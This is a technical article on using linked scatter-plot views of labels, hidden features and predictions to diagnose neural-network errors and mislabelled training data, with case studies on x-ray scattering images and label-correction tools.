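Huang and colleagues use the opacity of each dot to show the size of the prediction error, so a user can look for regions where the network does badly before selecting anything. The 2019 version measured an image's error as the Euclidean or cosine distance between its label and prediction vectors, which combines all 17 attributes into one number. Different patterns of error can therefore produce dots that look the same. If 16 scores are perfect and one is off by 0.9, the Euclidean distance is 0.9. If all 17 are off by 0.22, it is $0.22\sqrt{17} \approx 0.91$, although every decision is correct because no score has crossed the cut-off.

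Next, the user lassoes some dots and can save the selection as a group. The 2019 interface lists the true and false positives and negatives for each group, along with precision, recall and their harmonic mean, the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} .$$

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A group with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.3 has an F1 of 0.45, whereas the ordinary average of the two is 0.6.

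Lassoing is subjective, since two people may draw the boundary of a cluster differently. The 2020 system can also regroup images automatically, using either k-means or DBSCAN. K-means requires the user to choose the number of groups, $K$. It places $K$ centres, assigns each image to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Every image, even an outlier, ends up in a group, and the groups tend to be round. DBSCAN requires a radius and a minimum number of neighbours. A point with enough neighbours within the radius is a core point. Core points within the radius of each other join the same cluster, other points join the cluster of a core point within the radius, and any points left over count as noise. DBSCAN can find long, curved clusters, but a single radius rarely suits both crowded and sparse regions, and t-SNE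 plots don't preserve density reliably.

### Attribute flowers

Huang and colleagues designed the attribute flower to show which attributes the network got wrong, which a dot cannot do. The flower is a small round chart with one coloured petal per attribute. In the 2019 version, the user picks the attributes of interest and can replace the dots in the scatter plots with flowers.

The 2019 flowers have three modes, which show the label, the prediction, or both. In the joint mode, a petal has its attribute's colour if the label includes that attribute. A black border on a petal marks a false positive, an attribute that the network predicted but the label lacks. A dot in the centre shows the error distance of the whole image.

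The street photograph from the first section has the labels "car" and "dog" and the predictions "car" and "bicycle". In the joint mode, it would have coloured petals for car and dog and a black-bordered petal for bicycle. The other two modes show labels and predictions separately. The petal for "car", a true positive, appears in both. The petal for "dog", a false negative, appears only in the label mode, and the petal for "bicycle", a false positive, appears only in the prediction mode. An attribute without a petal in either mode is a true negative.

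Flowers take up more room than dots, and 17 colours are hard to tell apart. In the 2019 case study that uses flowers, Huang and colleagues showed only four attributes and zoomed in on one cluster.

### Combinations of attributes

A confusion matrix only works when each image has one class. When 17 attributes can all be present in the same image, errors on one attribute may depend on which others are present. Suppose a network detects 90 of 100 halos that occur without a ring but only 10 of 20 that occur with one. Its overall recall for halos, 83%, doesn't show that the network misses half of those with a ring.

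Huang and colleagues therefore added matrices and tables of attributes that occur together, so that users can start from a combination on which the network performs poorly and then inspect the images with that combination. The 136 possible pairs of the 17 attributes fit in a matrix, but the 680 possible sets of three don't.

Two effects can look like an interaction between attributes when there is none. First, if a network independently finds each of three attributes 86% of the time, the probabilities multiply, and it will find all three in only 64% of the images that have them. Second, the simulator selects modules at random, so the frequency of many combinations in its images depends on the program's settings and not on how often they occur in real materials.

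### The case studies of 2019

In the first of the two early case studies, Huang and colleagues selected images that lay close together in the feature view and found that they were spread apart in the prediction view. Three of them, images 78, 79 and 87, formed their own cluster in both the prediction and label views. All three had a circular beamstop, which the network had detected correctly. So the final layer had separated images by an attribute that was barely visible in the feature view.

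Two other images from the same set, 84 and 88, were neighbours in the prediction view but far apart in the label view. The network had predicted "high background", meaning a noisy background, for both, but only image 84 had that label. When the researchers opened image 88, they saw some noise too. They suggested either correcting the label or adding training images that show which kinds of noise should count as high background.

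The second case study began in the label view with a cluster of images related to the circular beamstop. Huang and colleagues looked closely at six of them:

| Image | Circular beamstop | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| 59, 68 | detected | good predictions overall |
| 81 | detected | the network also predicted "ring", which was not in the label; enlarging the image revealed several dim rings |
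| 17, 82 | missed | the beamstop is at the edge or corner of the image |
| 83 | missed | the label in the original data was wrong |

Measured against the labels, the network made three false negatives on the beamstop and at least one false positive, the ring in image 81. On inspection, two of these errors turned out to be mistakes in the labels. The researchers attributed the errors in images 17 and 82 to the unusual position of the beamstop, and found similar images that fitted this explanation. They concluded that the training set needed more such cases.

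### The case studies of 2020

Huang and colleagues presented three further case studies with the full system. The first again concerned beamstops, this time images that were neighbours in the feature view but for which the network predicted different beamstop types. These differing predictions are more a nuisance to scientists than a scientific error, because the beamstop is part of the equipment. But it casts a shadow over part of the pattern, and software that analyses the image further has to exclude that part.

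The second case study started from the combination of "ring", "many rings" and "strong scattering". The network detected all three attributes in only 63% of the 54 images that had all three labels, and it missed "many rings" in some of the rest. Someone looking only at the recall for "ring" would not have noticed these misses, because the network can detect a ring in an image without detecting that there are several.

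The third case study, on the two cubic lattices BCC and FCC, produced the clearest result. For these attributes, the system showed 247 images with no true positives. Lattice types are hard to tell apart, so a low rate would have been unremarkable, but zero was suspicious. If the network had detected the attributes in just 2% of such images, independently of one another, the chance of no true positives in 247 would be $0.98^{247}$, or about 0.7%. The researchers traced the result to a naming error in the code that processed the data.

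Such an error can easily eliminate all the true positives, even if the network is working correctly. If a program swaps the names of two attributes, for example, each correct prediction of BCC for a BCC image is counted as a false positive for one attribute and a false negative for the other. The researchers might have noticed the same problem in a table of true positives per attribute, but the linked views also let them go from the count to the images and check whether the network's predictions made sense.

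The people who built the system worked through all three cases with scientists who knew the data. They did not plant errors to measure how many a user would find. The cases therefore show that the design can help users find real mistakes in the data, such as the naming error, but not how many mistakes they would miss.

### Limits of the design

Opacity works well for a single dot and badly for a heap of them, a problem that Huang and colleagues acknowledge. When $n$ dots of opacity $\alpha$ lie on top of one another, their combined opacity is

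$$1 - (1-\alpha)^n .$$

Five overlapping dots with an opacity of 0.2 have a combined opacity of 0.67, so a patch of faint dots looks like one strong dot. The views put similar images in nearly the same place, so overlap is most common in clusters. Zooming in and filtering out attributes that aren't of interest both help.

The second limit they give is that the plots get more cluttered as the collection grows. Flowers and dots that are readable for 1,000 images would completely cover one another for 100,000, and x-ray facilities have far more images than that.

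The third is that the system shows only the last hidden layer. Huang and colleagues planned in 2019 to include individual neurons and other layers, but the 2020 system still lacked them. A user who finds a ring missing from a prediction can see that the feature vector resembles those of images without rings, but can't see whether an earlier layer represented the ring and a later one lost it.

### What x-ray facilities have built since

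Later tools for x-ray images have mostly dealt with the shortage of labels and the size of the archives. Scientists across six research facilities funded by the US Department of Energy are developing *MLExchange*, an open-source web platform. *A machine-learning-driven data labeling pipeline for scientific analysis in MLExchange* (Chavez, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents three connected applications on the platform. In *Data Clinic*, users train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to a short vector and then tries to rebuild the image from it, without needing labels. In *MLCoach*, they train classifiers on labeled images. In *Label Maker*, they assign the labels, using the other two applications to speed up the work.

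Label Maker speeds up labelling in two stages. At first, the user picks an image and the program sorts the whole collection by the cosine distance between feature vectors, so the most similar images come first and the user can label a batch of them at once. Once there are enough labels to train a classifier, the user sets a threshold, and the program labels every unlabelled image whose predicted probability reaches it.

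In this way, one person labelled about 80,000 images from ten years of experiments at the Advanced Light Source, an x-ray facility in Berkeley, California. After the first 12,257 labels, Chavez and colleagues trained a classifier that reached 0.99 accuracy on both the training and the validation images. In one 42-minute session, the user labelled 6,588 images, which by hand would have required labelling 2.6 images per second without a pause.

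This efficiency creates a problem for anyone who later compares labels with features and predictions. If an image gets its label because its features resemble those of its neighbours, the label and feature views will match for that image whether or not the label is right. If the label comes from a classifier's own prediction, the label and prediction views will match too. The high validation accuracy may partly reflect this, since the validation images came from the same labelling process. Chavez and colleagues illustrate the danger with a batch of similar images in which one lacks the streak all the others have. They plan to add checkpoints at which users relabel a random selection of images.

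Label Maker also gives each image only one label. Chavez and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues' observation that scattering patterns overlap, sometimes without any correlation between them. They handle the overlap with extra classes such as "rings and peaks" (11,744 images) and "streaks, rings and peaks" (115 images). This works for a few patterns, but 17 independent attributes would give 131,072 possible classes, one for each of the label vectors counted earlier. In 2025, they still planned to support several labels per image.

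A fourth application, *Latent Space Explorer*, draws scatter plots of feature vectors. In *Unlocking Latent Dimensions*, Choudhary, Chong and colleagues (2026) used it to map about 1.5 million images from the Advanced Light Source. They trained a variational autoencoder, a kind of autoencoder that also pushes the vectors to fill a smooth, continuous region. Training took about 48 hours on 80 graphics processors, and the trained model turns each image into a vector of 512 numbers. They projected the vectors with UMAP and grouped them with HDBSCAN, a variant of DBSCAN that better handles clusters of different density.

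On this map, separate experiments form separate clusters, and the images within a cluster often lie along a line in the order the detector recorded them. Plotting the raw pixels with UMAP didn't give this arrangement. Choudhary and colleagues take it as a sign that the vectors capture physical structure. But some of the separation could come from equipment settings, which images from the same run share along with their materials. Wang and colleagues had already noted that such images resemble each other. Like other flat plots, the map can also make distinct clusters appear to overlap, and Choudhary and colleagues show some that separate in three dimensions.

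The application can also follow an experiment while it is running. Computing the vector and its place on the plot takes about 0.05 seconds per image. Allan, McReynolds and colleagues (2025) describe streaming data from a July experiment at Brookhaven's x-ray source to a model across the country at the Advanced Light Source, which returned a live view of the features. Choudhary and colleagues followed thin polymer films at Brookhaven and in Berkeley as they dried. The images traced smooth paths across the plot, starting with a diffuse halo when the film was wet and developing new features as the polymer became more ordered.

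They compared their network on these films with DINOv3, a much larger general-purpose model trained on ordinary pictures. For each image, the silhouette score compares $a$, the average distance to the other images in its own cluster, with $b$, the average distance to those in the nearest other cluster:

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)} .$$

The score ranges from $-1$ to 1, and higher values mean better-separated clusters. In the two Brookhaven runs, the specialised network scored 0.696 and 0.824, and DINOv3 scored 0.561 and 0.637. At Berkeley the two scored about the same. An algorithm found the clusters without labels, so the score measures how cleanly the vectors split into two groups, not whether the split matches a real change in the film. Choudhary and colleagues call the specialised network's advantage preliminary.

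These maps cover over a thousand times as many images as the 2020 system, but they show only the features, not labels or predictions. An autoencoder doesn't predict attributes, and most of the archive is unlabelled, so users have nothing to compare the features with. They can select a region and view the average of its images or how much the images vary, and they have to judge from that whether the group makes sense.

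The newest work uses AI agents for part of this search. *Agentic AI for Large Dataset Exploration and Knowledge Discovery at Synchrotron Facilities* (Hexemer, Zheng and colleagues, September 2026) presents agents that browse the Advanced Light Source's scattering data in response to plain-language questions, run analyses and flag anomalous scans. The conference abstract does not report how often flagged scans turn out to be faulty, and it leaves questions of trust, reproducibility and human oversight for the facilities to work out together.

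## What it means when the views disagree

When users compare views, they are usually comparing pairs of items whose dots lie together in one view and apart in another. Several things can cause such a conflict:

- Wrong label: a person or a simulator assigned a label that doesn't fit the item.
- Ambiguous item: more than one label is defensible, for example when an image has a moderately noisy background.
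- Missing feature: the hidden layer doesn't register the difference on which the label depends.
- Badly placed decision boundary: the features contain the difference, but the final layer draws the line in the wrong place. The decision boundary for an attribute consists of all feature vectors with a score of exactly 0.5, which means $w \cdot h + b = 0$.
- Code error: a program mixes up names, files or the order of the items.
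- Artefact of the plot: two dots are close together or far apart although their vectors are not.

The table covers every pattern for a pair of items and one yes/no attribute. Depending on the view, "near" means the two items have the same label, similar features or the same decision, and "apart" means they don't.

| Labels | Features | Predictions | Candidate causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| near | near | near | no conflict, but both items may have the same wrong label or the same wrong prediction |
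| apart | near | near | wrong label, ambiguous item, missing feature, badly placed boundary, code error, artefact |
| near | near | apart | badly placed boundary, missing feature, ambiguous item, wrong label, code error, artefact |
| apart | near | apart | small but real difference in features, memorised label, artefact |
| near | apart | near | varied class, wrong label that the network has learned, artefact |
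| near | apart | apart | wrong label, missing feature, badly placed boundary, ambiguous item, code error |
| apart | apart | near | badly placed boundary, missing feature, wrong label, ambiguous item, code error |
| apart | apart | apart | no conflict, but both predictions may be wrong |

The last row can hide decisions that contradict their labels. Suppose the network finds no dog in a photograph labelled "dog" and finds one in a photograph without that label. Both decisions contradict their labels, but the pair shows no conflict because the labels differ and so do the decisions. For a yes/no attribute, labels and decisions conflict within a pair only when exactly one of the two decisions contradicts its label. Users therefore also need a mark that compares each item's prediction with its own label, such as the opacity of the dots in the x-ray system.

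### Does a conflict mean that a label is wrong?

Linked views are attractive for checking data because of a simple inference: two items are near in features and predictions but apart in labels, so one of the labels is wrong. Huang and colleagues put it more cautiously, advising users to study such images for either labelling errors or problems in the model's design. To get all the way to a wrong label, the argument needs five premises:

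1. The vectors are close together in the feature space, as the dots are in the plot.
2. Items with close feature vectors show the same thing, as far as the attribute is concerned.
3. The matching predictions are further evidence of this.
4. Items that show the same thing should have the same label.
5. The program displays the labels that people assigned.

A user can check whether the vectors are close by computing their distance in all 2,048 dimensions, which is stronger evidence than the plot alone. Rauber and colleagues warn that an outlier may appear in a t-SNE plot from one random start but not another, and they advise discarding any part of a plot that scores poorly on measures of projection quality.

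Even if the vectors are close, the network may have missed what distinguishes the images. Meek (2016), in *A Characterization of Prediction Errors*, shows with a small example that data alone can't settle this in general. Suppose a training set contains two objects, one labelled 1 and the other 0, and the classifier has no feature that distinguishes them. The second label may be a mistake, with 1 the correct label for both. Or both labels may be correct, and the classifier may lack a useful feature, one that equals 5 for the first object and 7 for the second. The training set is the same either way, so no algorithm can tell which is true without further information, but a person often can by looking at the two objects.

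Larger groups provide more evidence about why the views disagree. If 200 images lie close together and all but one have the label "ring", a wrong label is more plausible than a missing feature that matters for only one image. If 40 of the 200 lack the label, a missing feature becomes a serious possibility.

If two points have similar features, their matching predictions add little further evidence, because the network computes predictions from the features, and similar features limit how far the scores can differ. A user who treats the predictions as separate evidence is counting the same evidence twice. Predictions from a second network, trained separately and preferably with a different design, would be more informative.

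Two images that show nearly the same thing can also have different labels for good reason. Noise in an image varies in degree, but "high background" is a yes/no attribute, so whoever labels the images has to choose a cutoff, and similar images will fall on either side of it. Some images have the right label but show the attribute in an unusual form. Images 112, 132 and 183 in the x-ray system have many rings, but a bright background makes them hard to see, and the network missed them. Huang and colleagues suggest labelling such images separately, which would change the definition of the attribute rather than correct a mistake.

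Comparing the views assumes that the program displays the right labels, and something close to this assumption failed for the two cubic lattices, BCC and FCC. Images labelled only BCC and images labelled only FCC formed separate clusters in the label view but were mixed together in the feature and prediction views. This pattern suggested that many of the labels were wrong, but when the scientists opened some of the images, they could see the marks of the lattices, spots of varying brightness along the rings, so the labels made sense. The researchers considered three other explanations before they found a naming error in the code: too few training images, features too similar to distinguish, and stronger signals that masked the lattices. The training set did contain few such images, which may also have contributed.

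Even if all five premises hold, the user knows only that one of two labels is wrong. Users usually then choose the label that most of the neighbours have, which fails when labellers consistently make the same mistake.

*KG-Neighbor* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) allows for these doubts by treating a mismatch between an item's label and the most common label among its nearest dots only as a candidate for review. A language model, or a vision-language model for images, then checks the item itself, without the plot as input. It judges separately whether the content supports the assigned label and whether it supports the neighbours' label. The paper classes the mismatch as a placement issue if the content supports only the assigned label, a label issue if it supports only the neighbours' label, a boundary case if it supports both, and unresolved if it supports neither. A photograph of a dog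 that is labelled "cat" and lies among the dogs would be a label issue, and an x-ray image with moderate noise would probably be a boundary case for "high background".

They also tried to repair the neighbourhoods. A language model first turns each item's content into short factual statements. The method then shortens the distance $D$ between two items according to how many statements they share:

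$$D_{\text{new}} = D\,(1 - \alpha S),$$

where $S$ is the similarity of the two sets of statements, from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment. It uses no class labels. Kim and colleagues tested it on eight combinations of a data set and a network that computes the embeddings, covering questions from programmers and bank customers and photographs of birds and flowers. The largest reductions in mismatches were among the placement issues. Label issues and unresolved cases made up a larger share of what remained. So some conflicts that look like wrong labels come from the way the embeddings arrange the items. The counts depend on the judging model, however, and Kim and colleagues state that the four categories describe a mismatch without establishing its cause.

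### Does a conflict mean that the final layer is at fault?

Another inference is that the network's final layer is at fault when two items are close together in features but far apart in predictions. Huang and colleagues found an example in a group of images with large errors, where the most important attribute was "linear beamstop". The network detected the linear beamstop in image 139 but predicted a wedge or circular beamstop for images 4, 38 and 44, although all four images lay close together in the feature view. The researchers concluded that the convolutional layers had computed similar features for these images, and that the final layer might be responsible for the different predictions.

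This reasoning assumes that the images are near in the features that count. The final layer responds only to differences along its weights, so two vectors can be close overall and still lie on opposite sides of a boundary. The distance from a feature vector to the boundary is

$$\frac{|w \cdot h + b|}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

For "bicycle" in the street photograph, the raw output is 0.5 and the length of the weight vector is about 1.20, so the boundary is 0.42 away. A change of that size in the right direction would reverse the decision. Any yes/no classifier has such borderline items, even one with the best possible boundary.

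Nor does closeness show which part of the network to blame. As the example of rescaling a neuron showed, distances between feature vectors can change while the predictions stay the same. This also happens if an engineer multiplies every feature vector by an invertible matrix $A$ and compensates in the final layer:

$$(WA^{-1})(Ah) = Wh .$$

Rescaling the features doesn't change whether some linear final layer can separate two groups of images, so an engineer should check whether a refitted layer would separate them better.

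The argument also assumes that the features are good enough to identify a linear beamstop. To check this, a user would need to find the images that really have wedge or circular beamstops. If those images are grouped separately from images 4, 38, 44 and 139, the features distinguish the types and the final layer's boundary is in the wrong place. If they are mixed in with those four, the features don't distinguish the types well, and moving the boundary would only replace these errors with others. A user can't tell which is the case from the four images alone, because they all have the same type of beamstop.

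Meek describes a more direct test for a misclassified item outside the training set, which is to add it with its correct label, retrain, and check whether the new classifier gets the whole enlarged set right. If it does, Meek calls the original mistake a boundary error, which more examples of the same kind might have prevented. If it doesn't, and the labels are correct, the mistake is either a representation error or a learner error. In a representation error, no classifier of the chosen kind can fit the training set with the available features. In a learner error, one can, but the training procedure doesn't select it, perhaps because the procedure penalises large weights. Meek proves that every prediction error is one of these three types or is caused by wrong labels in the training set.

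An engineer could apply this test to the final layer alone by keeping the hidden layers fixed and retraining only the last one. But the test is too easy to pass with a small collection. A final layer for one attribute has 2,049 adjustable numbers, made up of 2,048 weights and a bias. Fitting 1,000 images exactly means solving 1,000 linear equations, and with more unknowns than equations, a solution almost always exists, even for random labels. A refitted layer could classify every image in the x-ray system's plots correctly and still be useless on new ones, so the engineer has to test it on held-out images.

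If the new layer also does better on held-out images, the improvement may come from its training data. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that rely on misleading clues. In one of its data sets, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, so a network can do well on average by using the background but fail on waterbirds photographed on land. Retraining only the final layer on held-out images can help if the hidden layers have learned to recognise the birds themselves.

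Hill and colleagues found that the benefit of retraining the final layer depended on the balance of the held-out data. Retraining brought no improvement when rare combinations such as waterbirds on land were as rare as in the original training set, but with better-balanced data, a new layer of the same kind as the old one sharply raised accuracy on the worst-affected group. The team had first suspected that retraining helps because neural collapse distorts the original final layer, but on four standard data sets, collapse did not seem to occur within the usual length of training.

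The beamstop errors don't necessarily mean that the final layer needs replacing, and Huang and colleagues didn't propose replacing it for this case. They attributed the errors to the small size of the beamstops and the dark backgrounds, and suggested extending the convolutional layers and training on more images so that the types would separate in the feature space. That remedy fits a missing feature better than a faulty final layer. A quick experiment could help decide between the two by retraining the existing final layer on held-out images in which every type of beamstop appears equally often against dark and light backgrounds, then testing it on other images. If it still confuses the types, the features are the more likely problem.

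The network detected "many rings" in image 77 but missed it in image 296, a close neighbour in the feature view. In both images the centre of the rings lies near an edge or corner, but the rings in image 296 are less complete. Huang and colleagues judged that the features were correct and proposed replacing the final layer with another classifier, such as a support vector machine. A basic support vector machine also draws a flat boundary, placed to leave the widest possible gap, or margin, between the two classes. It is not obvious that this would help with unusual images, since Hill and colleagues found that margin size on the training data was a poor guide to accuracy on individual groups. If image 296 scored just below 0.5, lowering the cut-off for "many rings" would be a simpler remedy, though it would also produce more false positives.

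Looking at more layers may not show which one is faulty. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues asked nine students to trace confusing images back through a network's layers until the confusion became less noticeable. The students chose widely different layers, and the researchers concluded that their tool can indicate a range of suspect layers but can't pinpoint one.

### Early evidence from digits and photographs

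Rauber and colleagues tested early on whether one can learn anything about a classifier's errors from plots of its hidden features. They used three collections of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers photographed in the street (SVHN), and photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10). For each collection they trained a simple network with four hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each, and a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. They then recorded a hidden layer's activations for 2,000 random test images from each collection and projected them with t-SNE.

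They measured how well the classes separated with the neighbourhood hit, the average share of a point's nearest neighbours in a plot that have the same class as the point:

$$\text{NH} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\text{number of the } k \text{ dots nearest to } i \text{ that have the class of } i}{k}.$$

Rauber and colleagues set $k = 6$. With ten equally common classes, randomly scattered dots would have an NH of about 10%. The share of neighbours in the plot that have different labels is $1 - \text{NH}$, which measures how often the plot and the labels disagree.

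| Images | Vectors plotted | Neighbourhood hit | Accuracy on the full test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | raw pixels | 89.12% | – |
| Handwritten digits | simple network, last hidden layer, untrained | 83.78% | – |
| Handwritten digits | simple network, last hidden layer, trained | 98.36% | 98.52% |
| House numbers | simple network, last hidden layer, untrained | 20.94% | – |
| House numbers | simple network, first hidden layer, trained | 52.78% | 77.38% |
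| House numbers | simple network, last hidden layer, trained | 67% | 77.38% |
| House numbers | convolutional network, last hidden layer, trained | 85.02% | 93.76% |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional network, last hidden layer, trained | 53.43% | 79.19% |

On handwritten digits, training raised the neighbourhood hit from 83.78% to 98.36%. The untrained network's score surprised the researchers, who had expected random weights to separate the classes much worse than the raw pixels do. Tidy clusters are therefore weak evidence that a network has learned anything, unless one compares them with a plot of the raw pixels or of the untrained network.

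For house numbers, the convolutional network had both a higher neighbourhood hit and higher accuracy than the simple one. Across collections, a higher neighbourhood hit doesn't always go with higher accuracy. The CIFAR-10 plot has a neighbourhood hit of 53%, against 67% for the plot of the simple network's last layer for house numbers, yet the CIFAR-10 network is slightly more accurate. This can happen because the final layer uses all the hidden features, while a two-dimensional plot can hide directions that separate the classes. Rauber and colleagues similarly argue that clear separation in a single plot implies an easy classification task, but poor separation doesn't imply a difficult one.

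The CIFAR-10 figure also shows that disagreement between neighbours is not enough reason to suspect a label. Each of the 2,000 images has six neighbours, and the labels differ in about 5,600 of the 12,000 comparisons. For the trained network on handwritten digits, the number is about 200.

Items in the wrong cluster were often misclassified, and their images sometimes suggested why. A three that the network classified as a five lay near the fives and looked like a five. A nine from the house numbers lay near the dark twos on light backgrounds, and a dark border beside it could be mistaken for part of a badly formed two.

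Each house-number digit splits into a dark-on-light cluster and a light-on-dark cluster, so images that share a label lie apart in features. When Rauber and colleagues retrained the networks on outlines, the paired clusters disappeared, and the neighbourhood hit rose by 9.06 points for the simple network and 1.43 for the convolutional one. Accuracy rose by 3.96 and 0.65 points respectively, or 1,030 and 169 more correct test images. The researchers attribute the convolutional network's smaller gain to its higher starting accuracy and to its filters, which can already detect edges. The experiment supports the idea that the split made the task harder, but it doesn't isolate the split's effect, since keeping only the edges also removes colour and much of the variation in lighting.

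They also plotted 2,000 training images of house numbers. The convolutional network's prediction differed from the label for only two of them, and one of those labels was wrong. The disagreement was still visible because the network had trained on that image without memorising its label. Two images are far too few to show how often such a disagreement means the label is wrong.

In the same plot, two sevens that looked like ones lay among the ones, though the network classified both correctly. Rauber and colleagues suggest that the final layer may have learned to work around the features for these particular images, in which case it might misread similar new sevens as ones. They caution against drawing conclusions from so few dots. The plot would look the same if the features differed slightly and the final layer used that difference correctly. Testing the network on new sevens of this shape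 would help distinguish the two explanations.

### What later work confirms and corrects

In *Projections as Visual Aids for Classification System Design*, Rauber, Falcão and Telea (2017) extended the idea to predicting a classifier's accuracy before anyone builds it. They found that the arrangement of classes in a plot often predicts accuracy well, and they described cases in which it does not. They also criticised an earlier study for reducing each plot to a silhouette score, which can be low for a class that forms several compact groups. Suppose class A forms two equally large, tight clumps at positions 0 and 10 on a line, and class B forms one at position 5. An item of class A is on average about 5 away from both its own class and class B, so its silhouette score is about 0. But its neighbourhood hit is 100%, because all its nearest neighbours belong to class A. The house numbers, with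 two clusters per digit, are a real example.

*Linking data separation, visual separation, and classifier performance using pseudo-labeling* (Benato, Falcão and Telea, 2023) summarises the 2017 results more narrowly, saying that separation and accuracy went together when separation was medium or high, but that poorly separated plots gave no useful guidance. Its own experiments used five collections of microscope images of human intestinal parasites, with labels for only 1% of the images. The researchers projected the features with t-SNE, spread the labels to nearby dots, and trained a classifier with the resulting labels. They report a strong correlation between the separation of the classes in the feature space, their separation in the plot, and the classifier's performance. Part of that correlation follows from the method, because the classifier learned from labels that had spread through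 the plot, and a plot with mixed classes would have given it worse labels. The result shows that a well-separated plot can be useful for labelling, but not that it predicts the accuracy of a classifier trained without the plot's labels.

A low neighbourhood hit may also result more from the choice of classes than from the network or the plot. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) describes a data set of six classes, with only one relatively well separated. Two others were mixed together, as were the remaining three, so the data may contain three clusters rather than six. A user who treated every mixed neighbourhood there as a set of suspect labels would probably waste most of their effort.

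The opposite case, one class in several clusters, can have several causes. Using photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues found that the class "ox" split into musk oxen and bulls, and "bison" into animals in cold and hot surroundings. "Tiger cat" also split, but one of its clusters contained mislabeled tigers. The pattern is the same in all three plots, so only by looking at the images can one see that "tiger cat" needs its labels corrected. For the oxen and bison, the researchers divided each class in two and retrained only the network's last layer, now with 1,002 classes. The network kept its accuracy and could tell the new subclasses apart because its features already separated them.

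## Finding and correcting wrong labels

When a prediction conflicts with an item's label, the label may be wrong, but a person still has to check it. Large collections contain more of these conflicts than anyone can check, so reviewers can rank them by how strongly the prediction contradicts the label and work down the list for as long as they have time.

*Classifier-Guided Visual Correction of Noisy Labels for Image Classification Tasks* (Bäuerle, Neumann and Ropinski, posted in 2018 and published in 2020) describes a system that lists possibly wrong labels for the user to check. The user trains an ordinary classifier on the existing labels and runs it once on every item, including the training items. The list contains only items whose prediction differs from their label, so a classifier with 92% accuracy leaves 8% of the collection to check. The user corrects or confirms these labels, trains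 a new classifier on the improved data, and gets a new list without the items already checked.

The list leaves out wrong labels that match the network's prediction, so it will be nearly empty if the network has memorised its training labels. If the list is too short, Bäuerle and colleagues suggest stopping training earlier or using stricter regularisation, which discourages memorisation.

### Three kinds of error

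A labeller who misunderstands a class makes the same mistake over and over, for example by calling every goose a duck. To find confused classes, Bäuerle and colleagues count the conflicts for each pair of classes:

$$\text{class score}(a, b) = \text{number of items with label } a \text{ and predicted class } b .$$

This is an off-diagonal cell of the confusion matrix. A high count may also mean that the network is bad at telling the two classes apart, so the user has to open some of the images to check whether the labels are wrong.

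A labeller can also understand the classes perfectly well and still mislabel one item. Such a slip hardly changes any count, so the second score looks at the item's own probabilities. With $p_{\max}$ for the probability of the predicted class and $p_{\text{label}}$ for the probability of the assigned one,

$$\text{single-item score} = \frac{p_{\max} + (1 - p_{\text{label}})}{2} .$$

If the network gives its top class a probability of 0.95 and the assigned label 0.02, the score is $(0.95 + 0.98)/2 = 0.965$. If the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, the score is $(0.50 + 0.60)/2 = 0.55$, and the network may just be unsure. The score equals $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(p_{\max} - p_{\text{label}})$, so it ranks items by the gap between the two probabilities, and every item on the list scores at least 0.5.

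The score assumes one class per item, but it also works for a single yes/no attribute if "present" and "absent" count as the two classes. For any conflict, it then equals the difference between the label (1 or 0) and the network's output. In the street photograph, the missed dog gets $1 - 0.27 = 0.73$ and the falsely detected bicycle gets 0.62, so a reviewer would check the dog first. For the x-ray images, this would give 17 lists, one per attribute, whereas the opacity of the dots shows only one combined error.

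The third kind of error is a near-duplicate, an item that got into the collection more than once. Its label may be correct, but repeated images give their features too much weight in training. If one copy is in the training set and another in the test set, the test also stops measuring performance on new items. The similarity score applies a standard measure of image similarity to every pair of items with the same predicted class, which is about 245 million pairs for 70,000 digits in ten classes. Items in a pair share a prediction but can have different labels. If two copies of an item have different labels and each item has only one class, at least one of the labels must be wrong.

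The interface presents these scores in a condensed confusion matrix. Labels with the most conflicts are at the top, and darker blue cells contain more items. Bars inside each cell show the distribution of single-item scores, and an icon marks near-duplicates. Opening a cell shows its images in a UMAP plot computed from either their pixels or their saliency maps, which mark the pixels that influenced the prediction. The images all have the same label and prediction, so their positions show only how they differ within that group.

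### Tests on digits and small photographs

Bäuerle and colleagues trained a simple network on handwritten digits (MNIST). It reached 99.3% accuracy, which left 490 of 70,000 images to check. One of these was a clear three labeled "five". They also found ones and sevens that are almost impossible to tell apart, and suggest that Americans and Europeans write these digits differently.

On CIFAR-10, they deliberately used a simple network with 77.13% accuracy, so the list contained nearly 23% of the images. In the cell for images labelled "cat" and classified as "frog", they found a real frog. It moved away from the cats only after they had removed other outliers and redrawn the plot several times. They also found five very similar pictures of an ostrich.

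To measure how well people can use the system, they planted errors in MNIST:

| True digit | Planted label | Images |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 1,400 |
| 1 | 4 | 700 |
| 3 | 1 | 700 |
| 8 | 2 | 350 |
| 7 | 3 | 175 |
| various | various | 5 |

They also duplicated five images. The predictions of a network trained on these data differed from the labels for 5.63% of the images, or about 4,000. Ten people, only two of whom had experience with neural networks, got a ten-minute introduction and then had 15 minutes to correct as many errors as they could.

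On average, the participants changed 2,902 labels, only 27.5 of them wrongly, and reduced the number of wrong labels from 3,330 to 477. Some of the changes counted as wrong actually corrected errors in the original MNIST. All ten participants found all the duplicates. Networks trained on the corrected data reached an average accuracy of 99.05%, up from 94.37%. The participants rated the helpfulness of the visualizations at 4.4 on average, on a scale from one to five.

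These results mostly concern confused classes, which account for 3,325 of the 3,330 planted errors. A participant could fix most of them by opening five cells and relabelling images in bulk, and missing all five single errors would have changed the result by only 0.15%. The network could also easily learn the correct classes despite the planted errors, since even the largest group affected only about a fifth of the nines. No participants worked from a plain sorted list for comparison, so the study can't show how much the plots contributed.

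### Confident learning

Automatic methods can produce a list of labels to check without any plot. The best known is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang described in *Confident Learning* (2019) and released as the open-source software cleanlab. The method needs only the labels and the predicted probabilities, which should come from cross-validation.

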